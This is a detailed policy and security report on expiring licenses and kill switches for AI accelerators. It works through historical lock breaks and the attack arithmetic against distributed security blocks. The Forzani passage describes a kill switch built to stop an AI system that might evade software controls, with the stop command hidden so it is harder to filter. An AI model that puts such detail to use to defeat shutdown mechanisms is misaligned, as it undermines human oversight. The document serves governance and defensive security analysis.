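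The phone also relies on a secret key, so a thief who bypasses its worn-out switches still can't read the data. An accelerator needs no secret to multiply numbers, so an attacker who wires around a broken switch has a working chip. The devices in *Unclonable Polymers and Their Cryptographic Applications* have the same limitation because they too protect secrets. One is a vault that erases its data after too many failed attempts, and another evaluates a secret function a limited number of times before destroying itself.

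A switch that breaks with wear could cap the total work a chip does in its lifetime, but it is a poor substitute for an expiring license. An issuer cannot renew a broken switch, so an honest owner would lose the chip after the same amount of work as an adversary.

### The cost of surviving an outage

The issuer has to choose how long each license lasts. Suppose each license covers 30 days of continuous running, and the chip loads the next one when the old one is used up. If the issuer stops issuing licenses to an adversary at a random moment, the current license has anywhere from zero to 30 days left, or 15 on average. Each stockpiled license adds another 30 days.

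An honest owner also can't renew a license when the issuer's servers fail. Without a spare license, the chip might stop within the hour. To be sure of surviving a 30-day outage, the owner needs a full 30-day spare at all times. But an adversary with the same spare can keep using the chip for 30 to 60 days after being cut off, or 45 on average.

If each license lasts *T* days and owners may hold *k* spares, an honest owner can always keep working through an outage of *kT* days. An adversary cut off from new licenses can keep working for (*k* + ½)*T* days on average and (*k* + 1)*T* at most. Shorter licenses bring these figures closer together. Thirty spare one-day licenses guarantee the honest owner 30 days and give the adversary at most 31. No choice of *T* and *k* gives the adversary less time than it guarantees the honest owner.

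An adversary with enough chips could do a large training run in a month. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible rate for an H100 in training. In 30 days they would do about 10²⁵ operations. As Ansari notes, this is the amount of training above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. With 100,000 chips, the same training would take about three days.

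By comparison, a fallback to 1% speed gives an attacker little, because the chip would take 3,000 days, more than eight years, to do what it could do in 30 days at full speed. An issuer trying to limit what an attacker keeps should therefore worry about one extra spare license before the 1% fallback. With a fallback to 20%, the same work would take only 150 days, and after that the fallback would have given the attacker more than the spare license.

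The issuer can ease the trade-off by giving a trusted cloud company a larger reserve than a buyer in a country where smuggling is common. It can also prepare other ways to deliver licenses. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or the physical transport of storage devices as a backup. If a courier can reach every data center within three days, owners don't need a month's reserve to survive a network failure. But a courier can't help if the governments that sign the licenses are in a dispute and nobody is authorized to sign.

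### Switches that wait for a stop command

A triggered kill switch is a form of remote off switch, so it spares honest owners from outages. Forzani (2026) designed one in a Princeton senior thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, and verified it in detailed circuit descriptions of two GPUs. A trusted external monitor sends a 64-byte message, and a small circuit on the chip checks it with a stored secret key, then disables or slows the GPU. A counter prevents anyone from replaying an old message. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, less than a microsecond at 1.7 GHz, and the circuit occupies less than a millionth of the chip's area.

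The design mainly targets an AI system that might evade software controls. The circuit monitors data on their way to memory, where neither the operating system nor the model can observe the circuit. Forzani also tried to make the command harder to filter out by hiding it in ordinary-looking sentences that the GPU could decode only by running a language model. However, a statistical test can pick out these sentences, and the decoding looks different from the GPU's normal work.

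As with any remote off switch, a state that holds the chip can keep it offline so that the shutdown command never arrives, without having to filter the chip's traffic.

A chip could have both a kill switch and an expiring license. Suppose the license lasts 30 days, there are no spare licenses, and the stop command has a 90% chance of reaching a careless cloud customer's chip. Adding the kill switch would reduce that customer's average use after a cut-off from 15 days to 1.5. For a state that blocks every message, the average would still be 15 days.

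## How have other locked devices fared in their owners' hands?

No manufacturer is known to have shipped an AI chip with an expiring license, but companies and governments have supplied many other locked devices to people who had reasons to unlock them. One of those locks failed within weeks, and another held for about twelve years.

### Four kinds of physical attack

Engineers commonly sort physical attacks on chips into four classes. In *fault injection*, the attacker disturbs the chip at a chosen moment, for instance with a brief drop in voltage, so that it makes a mistake such as skipping a security check. In *side-channel measurement*, the attacker lets the chip run normally and measures something that varies with the data inside, such as power consumption, to work out a secret key. In *probing*, the attacker connects to a wire in the chip to read its signal or impose a different one.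 In *circuit editing*, the attacker cuts the chip's wires or adds new ones.

The equipment ranges from hobbyist tools to semiconductor laboratories (the prices here are rough):

| Class | Typical equipment | Skill | What the attacker must repeat on the next chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Glitching electronics, from under $100 to several thousand dollars | Electronics and reverse engineering | The glitch, though the timing is roughly known |
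| Side-channel measurement | An oscilloscope and a current probe or antenna | Signal processing and cryptography | The measurement, if each chip has its own key |
| Probing | A soldering iron for wires on a circuit board, or microscopic needles for wires inside a chip | From hobbyist to laboratory specialist | The connection |
| Circuit editing | A focused ion beam, which can cost over $1 million but which some laboratories rent out by the hour | Specialist experience with similar chips | Every cut |

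To probe or edit the inside of a chip, attackers first have to find the right wires, usually by stripping the chip layer by layer and photographing each layer. Rambus (2015) lists ways to make the photographs less useful, such as shield layers and camouflaged cells. These slow an attacker down, but a state would have to map each chip model only once.

Petrie and Aarne want full security against non-invasive attacks, which leave the device intact, because an attacker can repeat them on many chips. They ask only for resistance to invasive attacks, backed by a housing that either records the attack or disables the chip.

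### A cheap tap on server memory

Intel and AMD processors offer a trusted execution environment for cloud customers who want to process secret data on somebody else's computer. This protected area should stay hidden even from the server's administrator. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules. It can also sign an attestation to show a remote customer that the protection is on.

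In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on these environments. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. For the first, Battering RAM, a team from Belgium and Britain built an interposer for less than 50 euros and used it to access protected memory. KU Leuven, one of the universities involved, says the attack leaves no trace.

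The second attack, WireTap, only records the traffic. Its interposer cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes.

Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. The WireTap team then extended its method to the newer DDR5 and called the result TEE.fail. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes building one for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated measuring equipment.

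Chuang and colleagues reconstructed a secret signing key without breaking the encryption. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the processor always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, as long as the encryption key stays the same. An attacker can therefore learn which ciphertext belongs to which value and recognize it when it appears again. Chuang and colleagues used a dictionary of these matches to work out the signing key while the processor was signing with it. The server was fully up to date, and Intel's system still rated it as trusted. With the signing key, they could sign attestations for unprotected programs.

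The researchers also got around Nvidia's attestation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the protected mode of these GPUs requires an Intel or AMD processor with its own protected environment. Nvidia also fuses a separate key into each GPU, and the researchers did not report extracting one. Instead, they passed off a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. A customer would have received valid attestations while the work ran without protection.

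A license issuer could be fooled in the same way if it relied on the server's main processor to report what the GPUs were doing. A license check inside the GPU is less exposed to this attack. The H100's memory is in the same package as its processor, so there is no slot for an interposer.

One stolen key can sign false attestations on any number of machines. But the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to one processor's ID, so an issuer might notice if thousands of machines used the same key. The attacker could avoid this by extracting a key from every machine. At WireTap's 45 minutes per machine, 10,000 servers would take 7,500 hours, or about a month with ten workbenches running day and night.

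Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists several affected generations of its Xeon processors, which first went on sale between 2021 and 2024, so the cheap attacks arrived roughly one to four years after the processors did. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change how these processors encrypt memory, so it cannot repair those already sold. Its earlier design for PCs resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel gave that up on servers when it raised protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

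Both companies replied that their products were not meant to resist physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also says that AMD plans no mitigations. AMD did release firmware against a different physical attack, on its security processor, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also calls that attack out of scope. So manufacturers can block some physical attacks with an update, but they can't fix a weakness in the memory encryption circuit that way. When the researchers announced TEE.fail, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

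Since then, defenders have turned to proving who looks after a machine. In Sakurai's scheme, a cloud company signs a certificate for each processor in its guarded data centers, and customers trust only those processors. This protects customers from outsiders who physically tamper with hardware, but it assumes that the attacker cannot get into the data center. AMD's technology similarly trusts whoever hosts the hardware to refrain from invasive physical attacks, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) notes. Neither assumption holds in the hard case for chip licensing, where the attacker hosts the hardware.

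### The limiter that Nvidia removed by accident

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to get them. Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on such cards. The company said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would stop owners from removing the limit. It also said going back to an older driver would not help, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*.

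Nvidia's Ethereum mining limiter on the GeForce RTX 3060 lasted a few weeks. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that Nvidia sent developers and Windows testers a new driver that lacked the complete throttling code. Owners only had to install the free driver to bypass the limiter, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*, though this worked only in some configurations. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* notes that by then miners could pass copies around.

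Nvidia then sold revised cards with a new limiter, which held up better. But miners recovered part of the lost speed within months, and in May 2022 two makers of mining software, NiceHash and NBMiner, restored all of it.

Nobody had to break the handshake, so it may have been as secure as Nvidia said. Engineers need versions of their software without the lock to test the hardware, and the device accepts these versions because the manufacturer has signed them. A maker of licensed AI chips would probably have such firmware too. It could reduce the risk by signing each test version for only a few named chips, so that a leaked copy would not run on others.

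### Paid features in Tesla's cars

Tesla builds some cars with hardware for features that the buyer can pay to switch on later, such as heated rear seats or faster acceleration. Until then, software blocks those features, much as a license check blocks a chip's computing power.

In 2020 a Canadian company, Ingenext, began selling a plug-in module for about $1,100 that gave some Teslas the extra acceleration Tesla sold for $2,000. Within months, a Tesla update made the cars detect the module and display a warning. Ingenext told customers to hold off on the update while it worked on a fix. Tesla could respond because most owners want its updates, but someone with smuggled chips can do without the manufacturer.

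In August 2023, three researchers from the Technical University of Berlin and an independent colleague, Oleg Drokin, presented a more thorough break at the Black Hat security conference. They showed that they could take control of the entertainment computer in recent Teslas by using inexpensive equipment to cause voltage glitches in its AMD security processor. This let them switch on paid features such as the heated seats and extract a key that identifies the individual car to Tesla. Tesla had introduced the AMD-based computer about two years earlier and could not fix the weakness with an update. However, the method required taking the computer out of the car and working on it by hand, which is a lot of effort to unlock a feature like heated seats.

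### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Game consoles are a closer match for chip licensing, because the manufacturer expects the owner to attack the device. Console makers often sell the hardware below cost and earn the money back on games, so piracy can ruin them. On the first Xbox, sold from 2001, secret start-up code traveled unencrypted between two chips, where simple custom hardware could read it. Many owners installed modchips, small add-on circuits that let a console run copied games. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) trace such attacks to implementation errors and to the security architecture in *SoK*.

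Microsoft designed the Xbox One, launched in 2013, on the assumption that the owner controls everything outside the main chip. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, explained that the chip treats all data it reads from the disk, flash storage and even working memory as untrusted. According to an attendee's account, 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), Microsoft aimed to make a break cost more than ten games, or about $600. Microsoft did not try to stop attacks that needed a chipmaker's laboratory tools, because those would cost far more.

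Nearly six years after the launch, Chen said that no hacker had cracked the console to enable piracy or cheating. Its earliest start-up code, the boot ROM, was not broken until 2026. The boot ROM is the one critical part that Microsoft could not replace with an update. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) describes it as small, hardened against glitches and full of random delays that make an attack harder to time.

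The researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One by using side channels to follow what its chip was doing, then glitching the chip's voltage twice during start-up. The first glitch switched off memory protection, and the second made the chip run Gaasedelen's code before it had checked any signatures. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the chance of success at about 1% for each glitch, so both succeed in about one of every 10,000 attempts. Finding good settings took millions more attempts. Microsoft cannot patch the flaw, but it affects only early Xbox One hardware, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) calls the method impractical for widespread use.

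An attack that is too slow for a gamer may be acceptable to a data center. At one attempt per second, the average wait would be 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours, every time the console starts. Few people would put up with that to play a game, but an AI chip can run for weeks between restarts. If a similar flaw let a state start its chips without the license check, it would lose very little computing time to three-hour starts, though it would still need to fit glitching equipment to every chip.

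### Nuclear weapons and military GPS

Two military systems have a better reputation. One is the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without authorization. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO allies, where foreign troops or a rogue officer might have seized one. Later versions lock up after a few wrong codes. Their designers also built them deep into the weapon, so a thief would have to take much of it apart to bypass them.

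There is no publicly known case of anyone defeating such a lock on a nuclear weapon, but also none of a state taking a weapon to its laboratory to try. American forces guard the weapons and would try to recover a stolen one, so the lock may need to hold only for hours or days. A smuggled AI chip differs because nobody would try to recover it. A state with bomb designers could also bypass the lock by removing the nuclear material and building a new weapon with it.

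Military GPS receivers are more like chips with expiring licenses, because they need new keys periodically. The satellites broadcast an encrypted signal for military users, and a receiver without the current key can use only the civilian signals. A captured receiver therefore loses access to the military signal when the key changes. The receivers keep their keys in tamper-resistant modules. Again, there is no publicly known case of an adversary using captured receivers for long.

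However, a GPS receiver cannot decode the military signal without a key, and rewiring the receiver doesn't help because the next key is not in the device yet. An AI chip needs no such secret to do its work. The captor of a GPS receiver also has less reason to attack it, because civilian signals are accurate to within a few meters and Russia and China have their own satellite systems.

### How far the comparisons go

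| Device | Who had it | How long the lock held | Cost of the break | Did one break unlock every unit? | Could the maker repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected servers | Researchers | One to four years | €50 to $1,000 | No, but one stolen key could vouch for many machines | Not on existing processors |
| RTX 3060 | Gamers and miners | Weeks | Nothing | Yes, in some configurations | Only on revised cards |
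| Tesla's AMD-based computer | Car owners | About two years | Low | No | Not on existing cars |
| Xbox One boot ROM | Console owners | About 12 years | Custom equipment and millions of attempts | No | Not on early consoles |
| Nuclear weapons | Guarded forces | No known break | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Military GPS receivers | Soldiers, sometimes captors | No known break | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

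None of the known breaks needed a state's resources. A few academics tapped a server's memory for $1,000, so a state could too. But Intel and AMD had never promised to stop this kind of physical attack, and Nvidia itself released a driver that disabled its mining limiter. These failures are a good reason not to build licensing on existing security features alone, but they are weaker evidence against a chip designed from the start to resist its owner. Of the four commercial products, the Xbox One came closest to such a design, and it lasted by far the longest.

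The Xbox One's security would probably have lasted much less than twelve years against a state. Microsoft wanted a break to cost more than $600, while a single H100 has typically sold for around $30,000. Gaasedelen presented the break alone, whereas a state could assign whole teams and use the laboratory tools that Microsoft hadn't tried to defend against. Many hobbyists also had little reason to attack the Xbox One, because Microsoft let owners run their own software in a separate developer mode.

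A chip license does not need to hold for twelve years, however. Keeping a state out for five or six years would achieve most of its purpose, because Petrie and Aarne estimate that by then newer chips would probably have made the locked ones too weak for the most advanced work. None of the six cases shows whether a lock can last that long against a state that can work on it freely in its own laboratory.

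### Is chip licensing just copy protection?

Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, argues that chip licensing is conceptually very similar to digital rights management (DRM), which publishers use to stop people from copying films, games and books. DRM also has to restrain the device's owner, and its record is poor. In 1999, about three years after the first DVD players went on sale, programmers published a tool for removing the encryption on DVDs. Rohlf grants that the part of the iPhone that guards its keys has largely held up, but he expects any adversary trying to escape export controls to invest far more than people who want to unlock a phone.

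The failure of copy protection on films is weaker evidence against chip locks than it first appears, because a film is information that can be copied. Once one person has removed the protection from one copy, everyone else can download the result. Chips are physical, so a state with 100,000 locked H100s would have to unlock each one. If each took a specialist a day, the total would be about 400 years of labor.

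But unlocking chips one by one is slow only if each chip takes much work. Owners of the RTX 3060 also had to unlock their cards one at a time, but they only had to install a driver. Modchips took more effort, but shops could fit them as a routine service. According to Rohlf, a programming error shared by every chip would make the attack cheap, but if the attacker had to extract a different secret from each chip with custom hardware, the cost would rise at least in proportion to the number of chips.

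Slow work on one chip can uncover a quick way to unlock the rest. Gaasedelen's glitches have to succeed again every time the console starts, but a single success was enough to decrypt all of its firmware, which anyone can then search for ordinary programming errors. A state could do the same with a licensed AI chip. Spending a year and destroying hundreds of chips to read the firmware of one would be worthwhile if the state then found an error that unlocked the other 100,000. Checking the license in fixed circuits spread across the chip, as Petrie's hardware design does, would leave less firmware to search.

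Part of the DRM problem also remains even if every chip takes a day to unlock, because AI models are much easier to copy than the chips that train them. A state that unlocked enough chips for one large training run could copy the finished model to any other hardware able to run it, including domestically made chips that never had a lock.

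## Can thousands of locks on one chip resist removal?

Petrie's September 2025 hardware design is meant to make every chip slow to unlock. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, scattered among its ordinary logic. Each block would check its own licenses and control something the chip needs to work. An attacker would have to defeat nearly all of the blocks, on every chip, without damaging the logic around them.

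Petrie argues that putting thousands of locks on one chip reverses the usual security problem, in which the defender has to close every gap and the attacker needs only one. The argument is sound if the locks fail independently, but much weaker if one method can open them all.

### Inside a security block

Each block runs the nonce version of the license check independently. Its usage allowance starts at zero and increases by a fixed amount only when the block receives a license signed for its own nonce. The issuer's public key is permanently wired into the block. Each operation uses one unit of the allowance, and the block stops its part of the chip when the allowance is zero.

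The logic that a block controls can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1, and sends nothing without a license. Other blocks could control the circuits that add numbers. To avoid slowing the chip, designers could put the blocks on paths where signals arrive earlier than they need to.

The firmware design counted clock cycles, but these blocks count operations, so an idle chip uses up none of its allowance. Counting operations also means the blocks run down at different speeds. The chip stops working properly as soon as its busiest essential block runs out, so the issuer would have to set the allowances with that block in mind.

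A small processor on the chip could collect the nonces and distribute the licenses. It needs little protection, because someone who tampers with it can block licenses but cannot forge them.

### The sums behind the design

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block. Petrie cites a compact version with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, this comes to 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

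To estimate how often a nonce might repeat, suppose a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, receive two licenses per block every day for five years. The issuer would sign about 3.65 × 10¹³ licenses. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new one matches any earlier license is about 10⁻²⁵. (Petrie reaches the same result but lists only 1,000 blocks per chip, which would make the chance ten times smaller.) Even if an attacker had all one million chips and made every block produce a new nonce each second for five years, the chance of any match would be about one in six million.

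On the same figures, the issuer would have to produce about 230,000 signatures per second to give each of 10 billion blocks two licenses a day, and the private keys would have to stay in well-guarded hardware. The nonces from one chip would take up 160 kilobytes. Petrie mentions roughly 10 kilobytes, which is enough for only about 600 blocks, and warns that even this could worry the owners of isolated data centers, since stolen data is easy to hide in random-looking numbers.

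### What redundancy is worth

Suppose an attacker can disable any one block without damage 99.9% of the time. If the blocks fail independently, the chance of disabling all 10,000 on a chip is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. An attacker who tried this on 10,000 chips would probably end up with no working chips.

The result depends heavily on the attacker's skill, however:

| Chance of safely disabling one block | Chance of disabling all 10,000 | Working chips expected from 10,000 |
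|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.005% | Fewer than 1 |
| 99.99% | 37% | About 3,700 |
| 99.999% | 90% | About 9,000 |

An attacker who reduced the failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would go from unlocking no chips to unlocking more than a third of them. Nobody has published a measured rate for blocks like these, so readers cannot tell from the table which row would apply to a state.

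Removing the locks would also take a long time. If an attacker edited the blocks one at a time with an ion beam and each edit took an hour, a single chip would occupy the machine for about 14 months. Petrie says the smallest features of chips made with processes below 7 nanometers are too fine for the most common kind of ion beam. But the wires in a chip's upper layers are much wider, so designers would have to keep any signal that could unlock a block out of those layers. Ansari thinks the design's main weakness is that the blocks are exposed, because they are spread over the whole chip with no single protective boundary.

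The calculation also assumes that the attacker must get around every block. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker would have to do this, and in another that they would have to disable the majority. The difference matters because AI chips can work with some parts switched off. Nvidia switches on at most 132 of the 144 processing units in the H100's design, partly so that it can sell chips with a few defective units.

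Suppose the 10,000 blocks were divided evenly among 100 processing units. An attacker with a 99.9% success rate per block would keep each unit intact with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so a typical chip would have about 90 working units. If the attacker's software could avoid the damaged units, the chip would lose only about a tenth of its performance, even though the attacker's chance of disabling all 10,000 blocks was practically zero.

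So a designer should count only the blocks that guard parts the whole chip depends on, such as the connections between processing units and memory. If there were 1,000 of those, the same attacker would get through all of them on 37% of chips. To restore the original odds, all 10,000 blocks would have to guard shared parts, where space and timing are tighter. A faulty block would then disable the whole chip for an honest owner, since the manufacturer could not switch off just the part that block controls.

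An attacker may also be able to write programs that avoid the guarded circuits. Petrie therefore recommends auditing the layout to make sure that each path for computation and data has several blocks guarding it.

### When all the blocks fail together

Ten thousand copies of one circuit have the same design flaws. If some unusual sequence of signals makes one block increase its allowance without a license, the same sequence will probably work on all the others, and on every chip of that model. If there is a 5% chance that the design contains such a flaw, adding more copies does not reduce that chance.

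Petrie's main remedy is to put several independently designed types of block on each chip. With three types, each with a 5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all three have one is about 0.01%. This assumes that the flaws are independent and that each type guards enough essential logic to stop the chip without the others. Teams that work from the same specification with the same design software may well make the same mistake. Petrie also wants the blocks to be small enough for outsiders to audit, and wants engineers to prove mathematically that the logic is correct. Such a proof can rule out many design errors but doesn't cover attacks that physically disturb the circuit.

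The blocks on a chip also share power and clock lines, so one brief voltage drop can reach all of them. Petrie replies that glitches are unreliable even against one security mechanism, and that an attacker would have to succeed against thousands of separate circuits. This would be a very strong defense if every block had to fail at the same instant.

But the attacker may not have to unlock every block at once. Suppose each voltage drop has a 1% chance of making a given block accept a false license, about the success rate of each glitch in the Xbox One attack. A block that accepts one keeps its new allowance while the attacker tries again on the rest. After 100 tries, about 63% of the blocks would be unlocked. Unlocking all 10,000 would take about 970 tries on average, or 16 minutes at one try per second. The attacker would need to find a glitch that doesn't crash the chip, because a restart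 sets every allowance back to zero.

Petrie suggests adding glitch detectors that reset a block's allowance. Even if each one detected only one glitch in ten, blocks would lose their allowances much faster than they gained false ones, and only about 9% would be open at any time. Randomizing when each block makes its check would also lower the attacker's success rate, but without detectors it would only slow the attack. Because the detectors are all copies of one design, they could all miss the same glitch.

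The random number generators also share a weakness. They use ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates whose timing varies slightly and unpredictably. A regular signal fed into the power supply can synchronize such oscillators and make their output more predictable. Combining several sources of randomness, as Petrie proposes, helps only if the same signal doesn't affect all of them.

### Is there room for the defenses?

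Ansari objects that 40,000 transistors per block "appears tight" once the designer adds protection against side channels and faults. Experience with smart cards and payment terminals suggests that such protection takes space, power and a lot of design work, which proposals for distributed blocks mostly leave out.

The budget looks tight even without these additions. The signature circuit takes 36,000 transistors, leaving 4,000 for everything else. At roughly 20 transistors per bit, a register that stores a 128-bit nonce needs about 2,560 of those, and a 50-bit usage counter needs another 1,000, before any logic to operate it. Unless the signature circuit can share its memory, almost nothing would be left for a glitch detector.

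Larger blocks would still fit on the chip. If each block needed 400,000 transistors, ten times the estimate, 10,000 of them would take up 5% of an H100. A manufacturer would notice losing that much of the chip, but could reduce the share to 0.5% by using 1,000 blocks.

Side channels are also less of a problem for the main design than Ansari's objection suggests. An attacker who measures a chip's power consumption is usually looking for a secret key, but Petrie's main blocks contain only a public key. This doesn't protect them against fault attacks, which can force a block to accept a false license without a secret.

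### Blocks of a different kind

Petrie sketches three further kinds of block, each of which leaves out something that might turn out to be weak.

One block design works without random numbers. Each block makes a unique nonce from its own ID and a count of the licenses it has used, and it stores that count in antifuses. Several blocks would probably share the voltage source used to write to the antifuses. An owner who disabled that source could stop the counts from rising and make nonces repeat in all of those blocks at once, unless each block confirmed every write.

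Another design avoids public-key cryptography, which future quantum computers may be able to break. The block and the issuer share a 256-bit secret key, which the issuer uses with the AES-256 cipher to answer the block's nonce. An attacker could steal the key from the block, so Ansari's worry about side channels applies in full. Giving every block its own key limits the damage, since an attacker who extracts one key would still have thousands left to extract on the same chip.

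Petrie gives the area of a suitable AES circuit as 20 square micrometers on an older 40-nanometer process. This must be a mistake, because that area fits only a few dozen gates, and even the smallest AES circuits need more than 2,000. A protected version with about 10,000 gates would be roughly as large as the main block's signature circuit. Thousands would still fit on a chip, so the mistake doesn't invalidate the idea.

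The last variant uses no cryptography. Before the chip leaves a trusted factory, the manufacturer stores 10,000 random bits in each block and gives the issuer a copy. To request a license, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the license has to contain the bits at those positions. This works like a bank that asks for the third and seventh characters of a password. As with the bank, each answer reveals part of the secret to anyone who sees it, and the chip's owner sees every answer.

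### How long would guessing take?

Petrie assumes that a block of this last kind receives about 100 licenses over five years, each good for a month of use. Together, those licenses reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret, so a new request would include 25 unknown bits on average. Petrie concludes that an attacker would need roughly 2²⁵ guesses, or about 34 million. If the block allows one guess per second, this takes about a year.

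This estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that every request includes the average number of unknown bits, 25. If the block picks new positions after each wrong guess, some requests will include far fewer, and the attacker will succeed mostly on those. For each of the 50 positions, the attacker has a one-half chance of knowing the bit and a one-quarter chance of not knowing it but guessing correctly, so the chance of a fully correct answer is 0.75⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. At one guess per second, success takes an average of about 20 days.

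The attacker would have to guess a false license for every block of this kind, but could work on all of them in parallel. If a chip had 1,000 such blocks, the last would accept a false license after about five months on average. From then on, the attacker could keep guessing while the chip worked. Each block would gain a month of use about every 20 days on average, which is faster than it would use that time up.

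In another respect, Petrie's estimate is too pessimistic. Although 100 licenses could reveal up to half the secret, they would typically reveal only about 39% of the bits, because the positions are random and many repeat. A correct guess would then take about two years. But a block that restarts frequently needs more licenses. After 200, the owner would know about 63% of the bits, and a correct guess would take only seven hours.

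Several changes would repair this:

- **More stored bits:** With 20,000 bits per block, 100 licenses could reveal at most a quarter of the secret. The chance per guess would fall to 0.625⁵⁰, and success would take about 500 years.
- **A longer wait after a wrong answer:** A delay of one minute would turn 20 days into more than three years. Honest owners would hardly notice, because they rarely submit a wrong license.
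- **A fixed request:** The block could keep asking for the same 50 bits until it gets them. The attacker could change the request only by restarting the chip, which would also erase any progress on the other blocks.
- **A limit on licenses:** The issuer could refuse further licenses once a block had revealed a set share of its bits, though an honest owner whose chip restarted often might then lose the use of it.

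Extra bits are probably the best choice, since they give a large margin and don't depend on a timer that an attacker might speed up. Petrie's variants are sketches, and each needs the same scrutiny as the main design. They could make the whole chip more secure, because an attacker would have to defeat every kind of block that guards something essential.

### The difference from logic locking

An existing technique called logic locking also mixes a lock into a chip's ordinary circuits. Engineers usually use it to stop a factory from copying a design or making extra chips to sell. *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the designer inserts extra gates at random points in the circuit. Each gate depends on one bit of a secret key, and a wrong bit inverts the signal at that point. The chip works normally once the designer loads the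 correct key after manufacture.

Logic locking uses a permanent key, so it cannot make a license expire. A smuggled chip would arrive with its key already loaded and keep working indefinitely. Petrie's blocks instead need a new answer from the issuer each time, and old answers cannot be reused.

Logic locking does have one advantage over Petrie's blocks. An attacker who cuts out a key gate has to know whether to leave the signal as it is or invert it, and the circuit diagram doesn't reveal which. In one of Petrie's blocks, an attacker can see that the switch sends data left or right, and only has to force it to keep doing so.

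Researchers have found ways to recover the keys, too. The best-known attack requires the circuit diagram of the locked design and a working chip bought on the market. A program searches for an input on which two possible keys would produce different outputs. The attacker tries that input on the working chip and rules out every key that would produce a different output from the chip's. One test can eliminate a huge number of keys, so a long key doesn't guarantee security, as *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) points out.

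Designers responded with locks in which a wrong key causes errors on only a few inputs, so each test eliminates very few keys. According to *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026), these locks force the attacker to run exponentially many tests but leave recognizable structures in the circuit. Other attackers accept a key that gives the correct output on almost all inputs. An AI chip that made an error on one input in a billion might still be good enough for training.

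The same attack would not produce licenses for Petrie's main design, no matter how many working chips the attacker had, because the chips do not contain the issuer's private key.

Some researchers have applied logic locking to AI accelerators. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ties an AI model to approved chips by hiding key bits in the model, so that it performs badly on an accelerator without the matching secret key. The scheme has 7,168 key bits and adds less than 0.1% to the computation. Li and colleagues call an accelerator with the key a license, but it only licenses the use of one company's models. The lock doesn't stop the chip from running other models, as an adversary with smuggled chips would do.

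### Has anyone built it?

There is no public sign that anyone has made an AI accelerator with distributed security blocks, and in April 2026 Ansari still listed this kind of off-switch as having no prototype.

That month, however, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI development, said it had built something related. In *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), its head, Anthony Aguirre, wrote that hardware security features on AI chips could be used to shut down AI models, and that the institute "has prototyped these capabilities itself". He gave no technical details, but his reference to features that chips already have suggests a simpler design than thousands of new circuits.

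Petrie now works there as well. His Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile, *James Petrie*, lists building hardware off-switches for AI accelerators among his current projects. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* lists a 2026 code repository by Petrie and Peter Drotos called "Security Block Architecture". So work on the design is continuing, but a repository is still far from a chip that outsiders can attack.

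The closest working hardware may be a single gate that *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) described in November. It sits between a processor and a small accelerator and is built on a chip with reprogrammable circuits. A separate authority encrypts each approved job and gives it a sequence number. The gate checks the whole job, marks the approval as used, and only then starts the accelerator.

In El-Hadedy's tests with a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 attempts to change a job or send it again. It added about 10 microseconds to each job, or about two milliseconds to each pass through the model, which takes 210 jobs. This is good evidence that hardware can require a fresh approval for every job with little delay.

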